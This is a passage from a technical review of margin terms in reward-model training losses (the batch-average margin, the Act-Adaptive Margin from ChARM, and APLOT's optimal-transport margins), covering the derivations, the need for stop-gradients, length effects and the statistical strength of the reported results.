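Qin and colleagues trained five models, each for one pass, on six preference datasets. The datasets were HH-RLHF (HH), OpenAssistant conversations (OASST1), WebGPT comparisons, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), Chatbot Arena conversations and OpenAI's summarisation data (TLDR). Each cell gives test accuracy in per cent with the plain loss, then with the batch-average margin.

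| Model | HH | OASST1 | WebGPT | SHP | Chatbot | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 58.92, 65.23 | 70.58, 73.06 | 57.07, 58.09 | 68.28, 69.53 | 62.53, 63.44 | 61.38, 61.74 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-chat | 69.42, 69.96 | 75.75, 76.84 | 62.50, 63.54 | 70.26, 70.59 | 66.20, 66.23 | 67.13, 67.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 67.59, 68.48 | 75.00, 76.72 | 58.66, 59.48 | 69.82, 70.19 | 65.05, 65.57 | 62.64, 63.64 |
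| Pythia-2.8B | 68.40, 68.71 | 74.89, 76.83 | 57.94, 60.04 | 70.35, 70.90 | 64.38, 65.46 | 65.29, 65.92 |
| Llama-7B-chat | 71.68, 71.95 | 77.69, 78.34 | 62.60, 63.32 | 72.39, 72.59 | 67.67, 68.28 | 73.72, 73.87 |

The margin helped in all 30 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.7 points. Most of the gains are too small to mean much individually. For example, the OASST1 test set has 952 pairs, so each accuracy there has a standard error of about 1.4 points. But chance is unlikely to produce 30 gains out of 30, so the improvement is probably real, unless the margin version got more tuning than the baseline.

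The largest gain, 6.3 points for Pythia-410M on HH, looks unusual. That model's baseline was almost 9 points below the next weakest model's, so it may have trained badly. For Llama-7B-chat the average gain was only 0.4 points, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off as models grow. Switching from Pythia-410M to TinyLlama with the plain loss gains more on HH than adding the margin to any model does.

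The experiments have no control that separates the effect of the batch average from the simpler effect of giving hard pairs more weight. Either a constant margin on the same below-average pairs or a constant multiplier on their loss would provide one. The focal losses in the Skywork comparison also emphasise hard pairs and did no better than the plain loss, but the models and data there were too different to rule out a benefit here.

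To test whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers, Qin and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of N answers from a chat model. N ranged from 2 to 256, and the prompts were 500 from the HH test set. They used two chat models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, and four reward models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the results.

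All the reward models had win rates above 50%. With the smaller chat model, win rates rose at first as N increased, then levelled off or fell slightly. Pythia-410M peaked at N = 64 and Pythia-2.8B at N = 8, though TinyLlama improved steadily. With the larger chat model, Pythia-410M improved clearly as N grew, and the other three improved less consistently.

Qin and colleagues plot the win rates without listing them, and it's not clear which answers the selected ones were compared with. A win rate above 50% would support the margin if the comparison was with answers selected by the plain reward model. But if it was with unselected answers, those picked by any reward model better than chance should win more than half the time, with or without a margin. A win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the exact values of N at which the curves peak are not very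 reliable.

### Why the batch average needs a stop-gradient

The batch average μ depends on the same scores that training adjusts. By default, the gradient calculation therefore also differentiates μ, and the optimiser can lower the loss by reducing μ instead of raising the low gaps. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating μ as a constant within each step.

To see the difference, let S be the set of pairs below the average, n the number of pairs in the batch, and w_i = σ(μ − Δ_i) the weight of pair i in S. Raising any pair's gap by a small amount raises μ by 1/n of that amount, which increases the loss of every pair in S. Each pair's push therefore falls by

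(1/n) × (sum of w_i over S)

In the example this is (0.56 + 0.78) / 4 = 0.33. The table shows the result, and its last column applies the margin to every pair, regardless of the threshold.

| Pair | Score gap | With stop-gradient | Without stop-gradient | Without stop-gradient, margin on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
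| D | 1.0 | 0.27 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Without the stop-gradient, training shrinks the gaps of A and D, two pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It pulls all the gaps closer together, whereas Qin and colleagues wanted a wide distribution with a long right tail.

The last column is worse still, because its pushes add up to zero. Adding the same number to every gap doesn't change Δ − μ for any pair, so the loss doesn't favor a positive average gap. A model that scores every answer the same reaches the lowest possible loss, log 2. The threshold prevents this collapse because pairs above the average keep the plain loss, which falls as their gaps grow.

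Qin and colleagues don't mention a stop-gradient. They define μ directly from the reward model's current scores, and say only that the method is efficient and allows real-time updates. They may have used a stop-gradient without saying so, so the published accuracies could come from either of two quite different algorithms. Chittepu and colleagues, who also take a margin from the scores of the model in training, state that no gradient passes through it. The ensemble method doesn't need a stop-gradient, because its ten models finish training before the final one starts and their strengths are fixed numbers.

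Even with the stop-gradient, μ rises whenever the gaps do. Under the plain loss, a pair's weight falls towards zero as its gap grows, but the batch-average rule gives every pair below the average a weight above 0.5, however large its gap. Training therefore keeps pushing these gaps wider, and several passes might inflate the scores far more than the single pass that Qin and colleagues used.

Training programs often split a batch across several GPUs, so anyone reproducing the method also has to decide whether to average over the whole batch or only the pairs on one GPU. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average is about 0.09 for a batch of 128 pairs and 0.5 for four pairs on one GPU.

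### Strength from labels that don't record it

Both methods are circular. Developers want a margin because binary labels don't record how strong a preference is, but these methods take the margin from a model that learned from those same labels. Unlike a human grade, which is a new observation of the pair, a score gap only combines information that the reward model already had.

Binary labels can reveal the strength of a preference when a dataset contains many similar pairs. If annotators choose the correct drug dose in 99 of 100 similar pairs, the plain loss is lowest at a score gap of 4.6. If they split 60 to 40 between two styles of birthday message, it is lowest at 0.4. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a neural network can learn such differences even when each exact pair appears only once, because it gives similar answers similar scores, but they warn that this signal can be weak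 and noisy.

Their simulations support both points. They invented a scoring function, generated 50 training comparisons from it and trained small networks on them, repeating this 100 times for each setting. The plain loss produced score gaps whose sizes correlated with the true ones. Adding simulated response times, where faster choices meant stronger preferences, improved the correlation. The method then needed only 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match the plain loss. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit, so they had added information about preference strength that the binary labels had not supplied, at least with so few comparisons.

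With enough data the labels could in theory supply it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimated scores approach the true ones, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The bound on the error of a score gap contains the factor

1 / (p(1 − p))

where p is close to the probability that the chosen answer wins. This factor is 4 for an even split, 21 when p is 0.95 and 101 when it is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the strongest preferences, which are the ones that get the largest margins under the ensemble method.

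The ensemble can still improve on an ordinary training run. Averaging removes some of the random effect of training order. More importantly, the ten models have trained on the whole dataset before the final model starts. An ordinary run may reach a wrong label before it has learned enough from similar pairs to detect the error, and the plain loss then pushes the model towards that label at full strength. The final model can discount the label from its first step. The reward models also start from a pretrained language model, which may have learned from its training text that a certain dose is lethal even if no other preference pair mentions the drug.

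The batch average adds much less. It is one number for the whole batch, so it measures how large the gaps generally are, not how strong a particular preference is. The only information it adds about a pair is whether that pair's gap is above or below the average, and the plain loss already uses the exact gap to set the pair's weight. APLOT also brings other pairs into the margin, but it does so with optimal transport, which uses more than their average score gap.

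Neither method can recover how strong a preference is when all the annotators agree. If every annotator slightly prefers one birthday message because its second line is nicer, the reward model will still learn a large gap between the two messages' scores, and training ten reward models will produce similar gaps.

The same goes for a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers. All ten models will learn it, and their average will inflate the margins of longer answers, as a biased language-model judge would.

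## The Act-Adaptive Margin, taken from how likely the model finds each answer

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it can assign a probability to any answer before it is trained on any preference pairs. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned these probabilities into a margin for training reward models for role-playing agents, which are chatbots that speak as a particular character. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to subjective tasks in general.

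One of the pairs in *ChARM* shows why this might work. Nobita, a schoolboy in a Japanese comic, begs the robot cat Doraemon for magic bread to help him pass an exam. In the chosen answer, Doraemon grumbles but lends it to him. In the rejected one, he stamps his feet and refuses. A language model trained on a lot of text about the comic should assign the first answer a higher probability, because Doraemon usually gives in. This information comes from pretraining, so the method is less circular than taking margins from the scores of a model trained on the same labels.

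Fang and colleagues object to margins that need a strength label for every pair, because the labels make annotation more expensive and because the margins don't use the reward model's own ability as a language model. They give no figures for the added expense, and grading strength adds little to the cost if annotators are comparing the answers anyway. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form that accompanies the later paper, that they recruited annotators by crowdsourcing and kept the pay rates private. The second objection is more convincing, since a margin from the language model could bring in knowledge that the annotators' labels don't contain.

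The margin also takes little extra computation. Both answers pass through the network anyway, so the only addition is the output layer, which gives the probability of each token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the open language model that Fang and colleagues used, this layer has about 0.5 billion of the 7.6 billion parameters, so it should add less than a tenth to the computation.

### From divergences to a difference of losses

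Let π_θ be the model's own distribution over answers to a prompt. Fang and colleagues imagine two more distributions, π_w for the source of chosen answers and π_l for the source of rejected ones. They measure how far the model is from each with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), which is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q gives less probability to what p produces. The margin starts as a difference between two divergences:

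M = D(π_l ‖ π_θ) − D(π_w ‖ π_θ)

M is large when the model writes like the source of the chosen answers and unlike the source of the rejected ones. Fang and colleagues interpret M as the model's confidence that the label is right.

Each divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy, D(p ‖ q) = H(p, q) − H(p). The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the average of −log q over answers drawn from p, and the entropy H(p) measures how varied p's answers are. Substituting gives

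M = [H(π_l, π_θ) − H(π_w, π_θ)] − [H(π_l) − H(π_w)]

Fang and colleagues drop the second bracket because it doesn't depend on the model. They then replace each cross-entropy with the language-modelling loss on the one answer in the pair, L(y) = −Σ log p(y_t), where p(y_t) is the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The result is

M = L(rejected) − L(chosen)

This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model finds the chosen answer. With M = 0.6, for example, it is e^0.6 = 1.8 times as probable as the rejected one. The full training loss is

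−log σ(Δ − M) + α·L

with α = 0.01. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning, presumably on the chosen answer. Training a reward model changes the network's internal states and can damage its ability to write in character, and the extra term is there to preserve that ability so that M stays meaningful.

The weak step is dropping the entropies. They don't depend on the model, so dropping them would make no difference if M were being minimised, but here the value of M sets the margin, so they matter. Suppose the chosen answers come from a varied source with an entropy of 2.0 per token, which the model matches perfectly. The rejected answers come from a more repetitive source with an entropy of 1.2 and a divergence from the model of 0.5. The original definition gives M = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The simplified one gives (1.2 + 0.5) − 2.0 = −0.3, so a label that should get high confidence is treated as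 doubtful.

Treating each answer as a distribution that puts all its probability on that one text avoids the problem, because the entropies are then zero and the simplification is exact. But the divergences no longer describe where the answers came from, and M only compares how probable the two texts are. M may still be a useful margin, but the derivation doesn't support that.

A model can assign a high probability to an answer that isn't good. Fang and colleagues built RoleplayPref, a dataset of role-play conversations with answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Doubao-Character and three sizes of Qwen2.5. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B will tend to assign higher probabilities to Qwen's answers. If annotators prefer Claude's answer to Qwen's, M may be negative only because Claude's style is less familiar. The model will also tend to assign a lower probability to an original line of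 dialogue than to a cliché.

### How the margin changes the weights

Suppose the model gives the four example pairs margins of 0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3. The gradient weight is σ(M − Δ), as it is for any margin.

| Pair | Score gap | M | Weight without margin | Weight with margin | Share of total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 9%, 14% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 27%, 28% |
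| C | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 45%, 36% |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 19%, 23% |

The model assigns C's rejected answer a higher probability than its chosen one, so the margin lowers C's weight from 0.62 to 0.52, which helps only if C's label is wrong. *AMaPO*, a method for training language models directly on preference pairs, instead increases the weight of pairs the model ranks wrongly and reduces the weight of those it ranks correctly, on the grounds that training with existing margins wastes effort on pairs already ranked correctly.

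This margin also changes what the scores mean, in a way that a human grade doesn't. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of M, whereas a grade of "much better" gives a positive margin whichever answer wins. If many people judge a pair and a share p of them prefer the first answer, the average loss is

−p·log σ(Δ − M) − (1 − p)·log σ(M − Δ)

where Δ and M are both measured in favour of the first answer. For a fixed M, this is lowest when σ(Δ − M) = p, so

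Δ = M + log(p / (1 − p))

The second term is the gap that the plain loss would produce, so the reward model learns the sum of people's preferences and the language model's probabilities. For pair C, the score gap is positive only if more than 60% of people prefer the chosen answer. If a smaller majority prefers it, the reward model would score the less popular answer higher. Human-rated margins exaggerate preferences but can't reverse them in this way.

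Most real pairs have only one label, so training never reaches this exact value. But the formula shows the direction of the effect, and it suggests that a reward model could do better on unfamiliar topics just by learning some of the language model's existing ranking of answers.

### Answer length

*ChARM* sums the language-modelling loss over all the tokens in an answer. If the chosen answer's loss is lower by 0.3 per token and both answers have 200 tokens, M is 60. A pair with this margin would keep a gradient weight close to 1 until its score gap approached 60. A pair with M = −60 would have almost no weight.

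Answers of different lengths make this worse. Suppose the model has a loss of 1.5 per token on both answers, and the chosen answer has 200 tokens while the rejected one has 150. Then M is 225 − 300 = −75, and the pair drops out of training. If the shorter answer had been chosen, M would be +75 and the pair would have full weight. The reward model would therefore train almost entirely on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen, and would probably learn to prefer short answers.

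Dividing each loss by the number of tokens avoids this. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) makes the same correction to the log-likelihoods used as rewards in preference training, because length is probably irrelevant to harmfulness, though it may be somewhat related to helpfulness. SimPO, a variant of DPO, also normalises by length, as *SLIME* (2026) notes.

*ChARM* doesn't mention dividing by length, but two details suggest that Fang and colleagues did. First, one step of their method adds M to the reward model's score gap to decide which new pairs to trust, and margins of 60 or 75 would make the score gap irrelevant. Second, with a summed loss of 300, the fine-tuning term would be 0.01 × 300 = 3, over four times the preference loss at the start of training (0.69). This seems too large for a term they describe as regularisation. Common training libraries average the loss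 over tokens by default, so the code may well have divided by length even though the formula doesn't show it.

Averaging gives almost no margin to a pair whose answers differ in only one token, even if one answer is far better. If two 200-token answers are identical except for the drug dose, and the model assigns the lethal dose a probability 1,000 times lower than the right one, the summed margin is log 1000 = 6.9 but the averaged margin is only 0.03. A difference in style that runs through the whole answer gets a much larger averaged margin.

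### What happens if gradients pass through the margin

Like the batch average, M depends on the network being trained, so without a stop-gradient, training can lower the loss by reducing M. Since M = L(rejected) − L(chosen), reducing it means making the rejected answer more probable and the chosen one less probable.

The loss changes with M at a rate of w = σ(M − Δ), the same gradient weight as before. This gives the following pushes on the language-modelling losses:

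- The rejected answer's loss gets a downward push of w.
- The chosen answer's loss gets an upward push of w from the margin and a downward push of α = 0.01 from the fine-tuning term.

The fine-tuning term is far too weak to prevent the problem. The margin's push is 20 times as strong as the term's for pair A and more than 50 times as strong for pair C. The term is stronger only when w drops below 0.01, which requires Δ − M to exceed 4.6. It also does nothing to stop the rejected answer from becoming more probable.

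Training could even lower the loss without the model learning to score answers. If every score gap stays at 0 and M falls from 0 to −4.6, the preference loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, while the fine-tuning term rises by at most 0.046. *SLIME* describes a related flaw in losses such as DPO's, which a model can "game" by making the chosen answer less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. In both cases the loss depends only on a difference, so training can reduce it without making the chosen answer more likely.

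A stop-gradient removes this shortcut, so the fine-tuning term works as Fang and colleagues intended. *ChARM* doesn't mention a stop-gradient and writes M as a function of the parameters being trained. Its results give some evidence that the code used one, because the margin still raised accuracy considerably when Fang and colleagues removed the fine-tuning term, and the shortcut would have been penalised even less without that term. Checking the code would settle both this question and the one about length. *ChARM* gives a web address for the code, but the abstract of the 2026 paper says that code and data "will be released upon acceptance". Anyone who implements the method from the formulas alone should average over tokens and add the stop-gradient.

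### Accuracy on role-play

Fang and colleagues trained one reward model for the character's attractiveness, which includes emotion, style and interaction, and another for consistency, or how well the answer fits the character's identity and background. Experts labelled 4,600 pairs for attractiveness and 4,873 for consistency, marking only which answer was better. The table shows how often each reward model matched human labels, for characters in the training data and for new ones.

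| Training | Consistency, seen | Consistency, new | Attractiveness, seen | Attractiveness, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Margin, no fine-tuning term | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Margin and fine-tuning term | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| Both, with self-evolution | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

The "13% improvement" in the abstract is a gain of 13 percentage points from the first row to the last. Most of this gain doesn't depend on self-evolution, a procedure for adding training pairs. The margin and the fine-tuning term together raise the average by 12.1 points for consistency and 11.3 for attractiveness.

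These gains are much larger than those from any other margin in a reward model, and sampling error can't explain them. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2, so each test probably had 500 pairs, which makes the standard error about 2 points. But the plain reward models were very weak. On new characters they did no better than guessing, even after two passes through more than 4,500 expert-labelled pairs. A better-tuned baseline might have closed much of the gap.

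On new characters, the margin accounts for nearly all of the gain, adding 11.8 points for consistency and 6.2 for attractiveness, while the fine-tuning term adds 1 point or less. On characters seen in training, the fine-tuning term adds more than the margin does, with gains of 6.4 points for consistency and 8.8 for attractiveness. Fang and colleagues didn't test the plain loss with the fine-tuning term, so this term, a regulariser, might produce some of the gain they credit to their method even without a margin.

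The gain on new characters is what one would expect if the reward model had absorbed the language model's probabilities. An easy check would be to measure how often M alone is positive on the test pairs. If M alone picked the preferred answer about 60% of the time, developers could get much of the benefit by adding M to a plain reward model's score. *ChARM* doesn't report this test, or one with M shuffled between pairs.

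Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots with DPO on 6,864 dialogues. The table compares the chatbots on CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, and on the team's own RoleplayEval, where GPT-4o scores answers from 1 to 5. The table leaves out self-evolution, which changed the averages by no more than 0.05.

| Chatbot | Reward model | CharacterEval | RoleplayEval, Chinese | RoleplayEval, English |
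|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (no DPO) | 3.25 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With margin | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None (no DPO) | 3.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Plain | 3.51 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | With margin | 3.73 | 4.05 | 4.08 |

The margin led to a better chatbot in every comparison, which is useful evidence because most work on margins only measures the reward model's accuracy. On RoleplayEval, though, the smaller chatbot trained with the margin was only about as good as it was without DPO, while training with the plain reward model made it worse. Five annotators also preferred the 32-billion-parameter chatbot to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro-Character on 200 samples, but this doesn't help to evaluate the margin because they didn't compare it with a chatbot trained on plain rewards.

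### Self-evolution

Because M needs no strength label, Fang and colleagues could also use it to pick extra training pairs from a pool of 20,000 without human labels. They first train a seed reward model on the expert pairs. For each pair in the pool they then compute a quality score

Q = G + M

where G is the seed model's score gap. Two thresholds divide the pool. Pairs above the upper one go straight into the training set, pairs between the two wait for the next round, and pairs below the lower one need rewriting first. The reward model trains again on the larger set, and the process repeats. Fang and colleagues refer to a chosen and a rejected answer in each unlabelled pair without explaining how they decided which was which.

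The rewriting makes the rejected answer worse. A strong language model can make the answer duller, reply as the wrong character (so that "Doraemon" says he is Shizuka), or remove gestures and tone, such as the note that Doraemon stamps his feet. These changes make the label more reliable, but they also make the two answers easy to tell apart, and removing gestures and tone could teach the reward model to favour any answer with stage directions.

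Starting from 2,250 expert pairs, four rounds of self-evolution roughly doubled the training set and raised average accuracy on new characters from 58.8% to 62.1%. Training on 4,800 expert pairs without self-evolution gave a similar 61.3%, so the added pairs may have replaced roughly half of the human labels. When self-evolution started from the 4,800 pairs, accuracy rose to 63.1% after two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to noisy pairs.

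The final results on new characters, 64.4% and 62.6%, match the best round for each quality, which was the first for consistency and the second for attractiveness. Fang and colleagues seem to have used the test results to choose when to stop, so even the small gain from self-evolution is probably overstated. Self-evolution can reduce the number of binary labels needed, but training the seed model still takes a few thousand.

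### General tests and the 2026 version

Fang and colleagues also tested their margin outside role-play, on the cleaned Skywork set of 80,000 pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with no margin, with margins generated by GPT-4o, and with their own margin, then tested each version on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

| Margin | RewardBench | Its reasoning category | JudgeBench | Its maths category | Its coding category |
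|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 88.0 | 66.8 | 85.7 | 59.5 |
| From GPT-4o | 88.2 | 87.4 | 66.2 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| From the model's probabilities | 90.5 | 94.8 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 66.7 |

The Act-Adaptive Margin, which needs no margin labels, beat GPT-4o's margin on both benchmarks, which directly supports the second complaint. But more than half of the gain on RewardBench comes from reasoning, and a margin based on how familiar a text is could easily reflect formatting clues in that benchmark's maths questions. Accuracy on JudgeBench's maths questions fell by 10.7 points.

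JudgeBench is also small. The reported percentages fit categories of 154, 98, 56 and 42 pairs, which would mean the model trained with the margin got 234 of 350 pairs right and the model trained with the plain loss got 226. A difference of eight pairs could easily be due to chance. Both models score well below the 81.4% that *RLBFF* (2025) reports for the reward model that led the JudgeBench leaderboard in September 2025.

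The 2026 version has two forms of the margin and reports gains over the Bradley-Terry loss of 2.95% on general tasks and 4.85% on role-play. The general figure is in line with the earlier results, but the role-play figure is little more than a third of the original 13 points. The two papers may have used different test sets, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But an unusually weak baseline in the original paper could also explain a drop this large, so the later figure is the safer estimate of what the margin adds.

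## APLOT's margins from similarity and optimal transport

If two answers differ by one wrong digit, a reward model may score them almost the same. *APLOT* gives such pairs larger margins. Li and colleagues argue that a pair needs a large margin when its two answers are similar in meaning and the model barely separates their scores, and a small margin when the model already scores the chosen answer clearly higher. Otherwise, they argue, the model overfits the easy pairs and never learns to tell similar answers apart. Llama 2's schedule instead gave the largest margins to the clearest preferences. The batch-average rule also favours hard pairs, but gives them all the same margin.

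Li and colleagues object that Llama 2's margins require additional human annotation, though they don't estimate its cost. APLOT replaces the strength labels with the reward model's scores and its internal representation of each answer, both of which the model computes anyway.

The similarity of two answers doesn't measure how much their difference matters. A correct drug dose and a lethal one may differ by a single digit, and two birthday messages by a single line, so both pairs would get large margins, even though a human grader would call the preference between the doses much stronger.

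It's also not obvious that hard pairs are the best ones to emphasise. *REAL* (2024), which uses embeddings of the answers to choose training pairs, found that training on easy pairs produced larger gaps between chosen and rejected answers than training on hard ones. But the gaps were measured on the training data, where easy pairs would be expected to have larger gaps, so this is weak evidence against Li and colleagues.

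### Measuring how hard a pair is

Li and colleagues combine similarity and score gap in a single number, which they call a cost:

C = γ·S + (1 − γ)·(1 − σ(gap))

S is the cosine similarity between the network's internal states at the end of the two answers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. 1 − σ(gap) is the model's probability that the rejected answer wins, which is also the pair's gradient weight under the plain loss. The constant γ balances the two parts, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.5.

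The simplest way to use this number would be as the pair's margin. If the answers in the four example pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, pair C would get a margin of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.76.

| Pair | Score gap | Similarity | Margin equal to cost | Weight without margin | Weight with margin | Share of total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 9%, 9% |
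| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 27%, 29% |
| C | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 45%, 43% |
| D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 19%, 20% |

The hardest pair gets the largest margin, but its share of the total weight still falls slightly because its own weight was already high and can't exceed 1. With margins this small, even the intended rule hardly shifts training towards hard pairs.

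APLOT instead compares every chosen answer in the training batch with every rejected one, including answers to other prompts, and combines the costs using optimal transport.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from several sources to several destinations as cheaply as possible. Suppose two bakeries each bake half of a town's bread and two cafés each need half of it. Delivering all the bread from the first bakery would cost 0.9 to the first café and 0.3 to the second. From the second bakery it would cost 0.4 to the first café and 0.8 to the second. The cheapest plan sends the first bakery's bread to the second café and the second bakery's bread to the first, for a total of

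0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35

Sending each bakery's bread to the café with the same number would cost 0.85. A plan is a table T, where T_ij is the share of all the bread that goes from bakery i to café j. Row i must add up to the share that bakery i bakes, and column j to the share that café j needs.

Finding the exact optimum becomes very slow with more than a few hundred sources and destinations. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem easier by adding a reward for spreading deliveries over several routes. The program then minimises

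Σ T_ij·C_ij − β·H(T)

where H(T) = −Σ T_ij·log T_ij is the entropy of the plan, which is largest when every route carries the same amount. A small β keeps the plan close to the cheapest one, and a large β spreads the deliveries almost evenly. To solve this version, one starts with the table e^(−C_ij/β), rescales each row to its required total, then each column, and repeats until both are right. Cuturi reports that this is several orders of magnitude faster than the standard solvers.

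In APLOT, the chosen answers in the batch take the place of the bakeries and the rejected answers take the place of the cafés. Every answer gets an equal weight of 1/B, where B is the number of pairs in the batch. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Score all the answers and compute the cost C_ij between every chosen answer i and every rejected answer j.
2. Find the smoothed plan T, with β = 0.1.
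3. Give pair i the margin μ_i = Σ_j T_ij·C_ij.
4. Train on the margin loss −log σ(Δ_i − μ_i).

Optimal transport adds very little computation to training. A batch of 128 pairs gives a 128-by-128 matrix of 16,384 entries, so a hundred rounds of rescaling take a few million operations. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on the same batch takes on the order of 10^15.

### A batch of two pairs

The delivery costs above can also describe a batch of two preference pairs. They would arise if the two answers in each pair had a similarity of 1, answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0, both chosen answers scored 0, and the rejected answers scored 1.39 in the first pair and 0.41 in the second. The model would then rank both pairs the wrong way. The first pair is harder, with a cost of 0.9 between its two answers, compared with 0.8 for the second pair.

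With a smoothing of 0.1, the plan is very close to the cheapest one:

| | Rejected answer 1 | Rejected answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer 1 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| Chosen answer 2 | 0.497 | 0.003 |

The margins are therefore

μ_1 = 0.003 × 0.9 + 0.497 × 0.3 = 0.15

μ_2 = 0.497 × 0.4 + 0.003 × 0.8 = 0.20

The harder pair gets the smaller margin, the opposite of what Li and colleagues want. The plan minimises the total cost, and the cost is high when two answers are hard to tell apart, so it mostly doesn't match each chosen answer with its own rejected answer. Almost all of the first pair's margin comes from comparing its chosen answer with the second pair's rejected one. The second pair gets the larger margin because the plan compares its chosen answer with the first pair's rejected answer, which has the higher score.

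This would probably happen in real batches too. The internal state at the end of an answer depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so two answers to the same prompt will usually be more similar than answers to different prompts. In most applications of optimal transport, the cost is a distance, so matching similar things has a low cost. Li and colleagues also describe their cost as a distance, but it increases with similarity.

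Larger batches further weaken the link between a pair's margin and its own difficulty. In a batch of 128, a perfectly even plan would give a pair's own cost less than 1% of the weight in its margin. If that cost is 0.25 higher than the others, its weight falls by another factor of about 12. The margin then depends almost entirely on how the chosen answer compares with rejected answers to the 127 other prompts.

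The Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so the score gap between answers to different prompts has no clear meaning. If a model scored both answers about the drug dose 5 points higher, its loss would stay the same, but APLOT's costs would change. The scores may still be roughly comparable because one network produces them all, but the plain loss doesn't ensure this.

### The size of the margins

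Because each row of the plan adds up to 1/B, a margin is a weighted average of costs divided by B. Costs are at most 1, so a margin is at most 1/B. With the batch size of 128 that Li and colleagues report, the largest possible margin is about 0.008. For a pair with a score gap of zero, that margin raises the gradient weight from 0.500 to 0.502. Training with the formula as printed would therefore produce practically the same model as training with the plain loss.

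Li and colleagues also test a simpler rule, PointMargin, which skips the transport plan and adds up the costs:

μ_i = Σ_j C_ij

The paper calls this a "point-to-point" margin, but it also compares each chosen answer with every rejected answer in the batch. In the two-pair example, both pairs get a margin of 1.2. The sum grows with batch size. With 128 pairs and an average cost of 0.5, the margin is 64, which is so large that the loss would hardly distinguish hard pairs from easy ones.

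If β is large, the plan gives every combination the same weight, 1/B², so APLOT's margin is PointMargin's divided by B², or by 16,384 for a batch of 128. Yet in Li and colleagues' training curves the two methods behave similarly, and both do much better than the plain loss. It's hard to see how margins of 0.008 and 64 could have such similar effects, so the code probably scales at least one of them differently from the formulas.

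Li and colleagues write the row totals as N_i in one formula without defining the symbol, so each row of the plan might add up to 1 instead of 1/B. The margins in the two-pair example would then be 0.30 and 0.40, large enough to have some effect but still in the wrong order.

Alternatively, the code may compute margins on much smaller batches. Li and colleagues trained on four GPUs, so a global batch of 128 leaves at most 32 pairs per GPU, and programs often split these further to save memory. With four pairs at a time, a margin could reach 0.25. With a single pair, the plan has only one route, and both APLOT and PointMargin use the pair's own cost as its margin. Splitting the batch into single pairs would therefore turn APLOT into the simple rule that Li and colleagues' argument supports.

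It also matters whether gradients pass through the margin. Li and colleagues don't mention a stop-gradient or a rescaling in the algorithm or the appendices. With the batch average, a missing stop-gradient would make the model shrink correct gaps. With APLOT the effect would be less harmful, because the model can lower the margins by raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones, which mostly agrees with the labels. It can also lower them by making the internal states of chosen and rejected answers less similar, which might help it separate them.

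This effect is as negligible as the margin itself under the printed formula for APLOT, but it could dominate under PointMargin. In a batch of 128, the margin could push a chosen answer's score up to 16 times as strongly as the answer's own pair does. Training would then mostly teach the model to score every chosen answer above every rejected answer in the batch, even when they answer different prompts. Li and colleagues link to their code, so readers could check the lines that compute the margin to see which of these algorithms produced the results.

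### Results on a small model

Li and colleagues report their results without error bars, and nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction. For their first comparison, they trained gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google, on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The table gives accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and three other tests. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench column shows agreement with human judgements.

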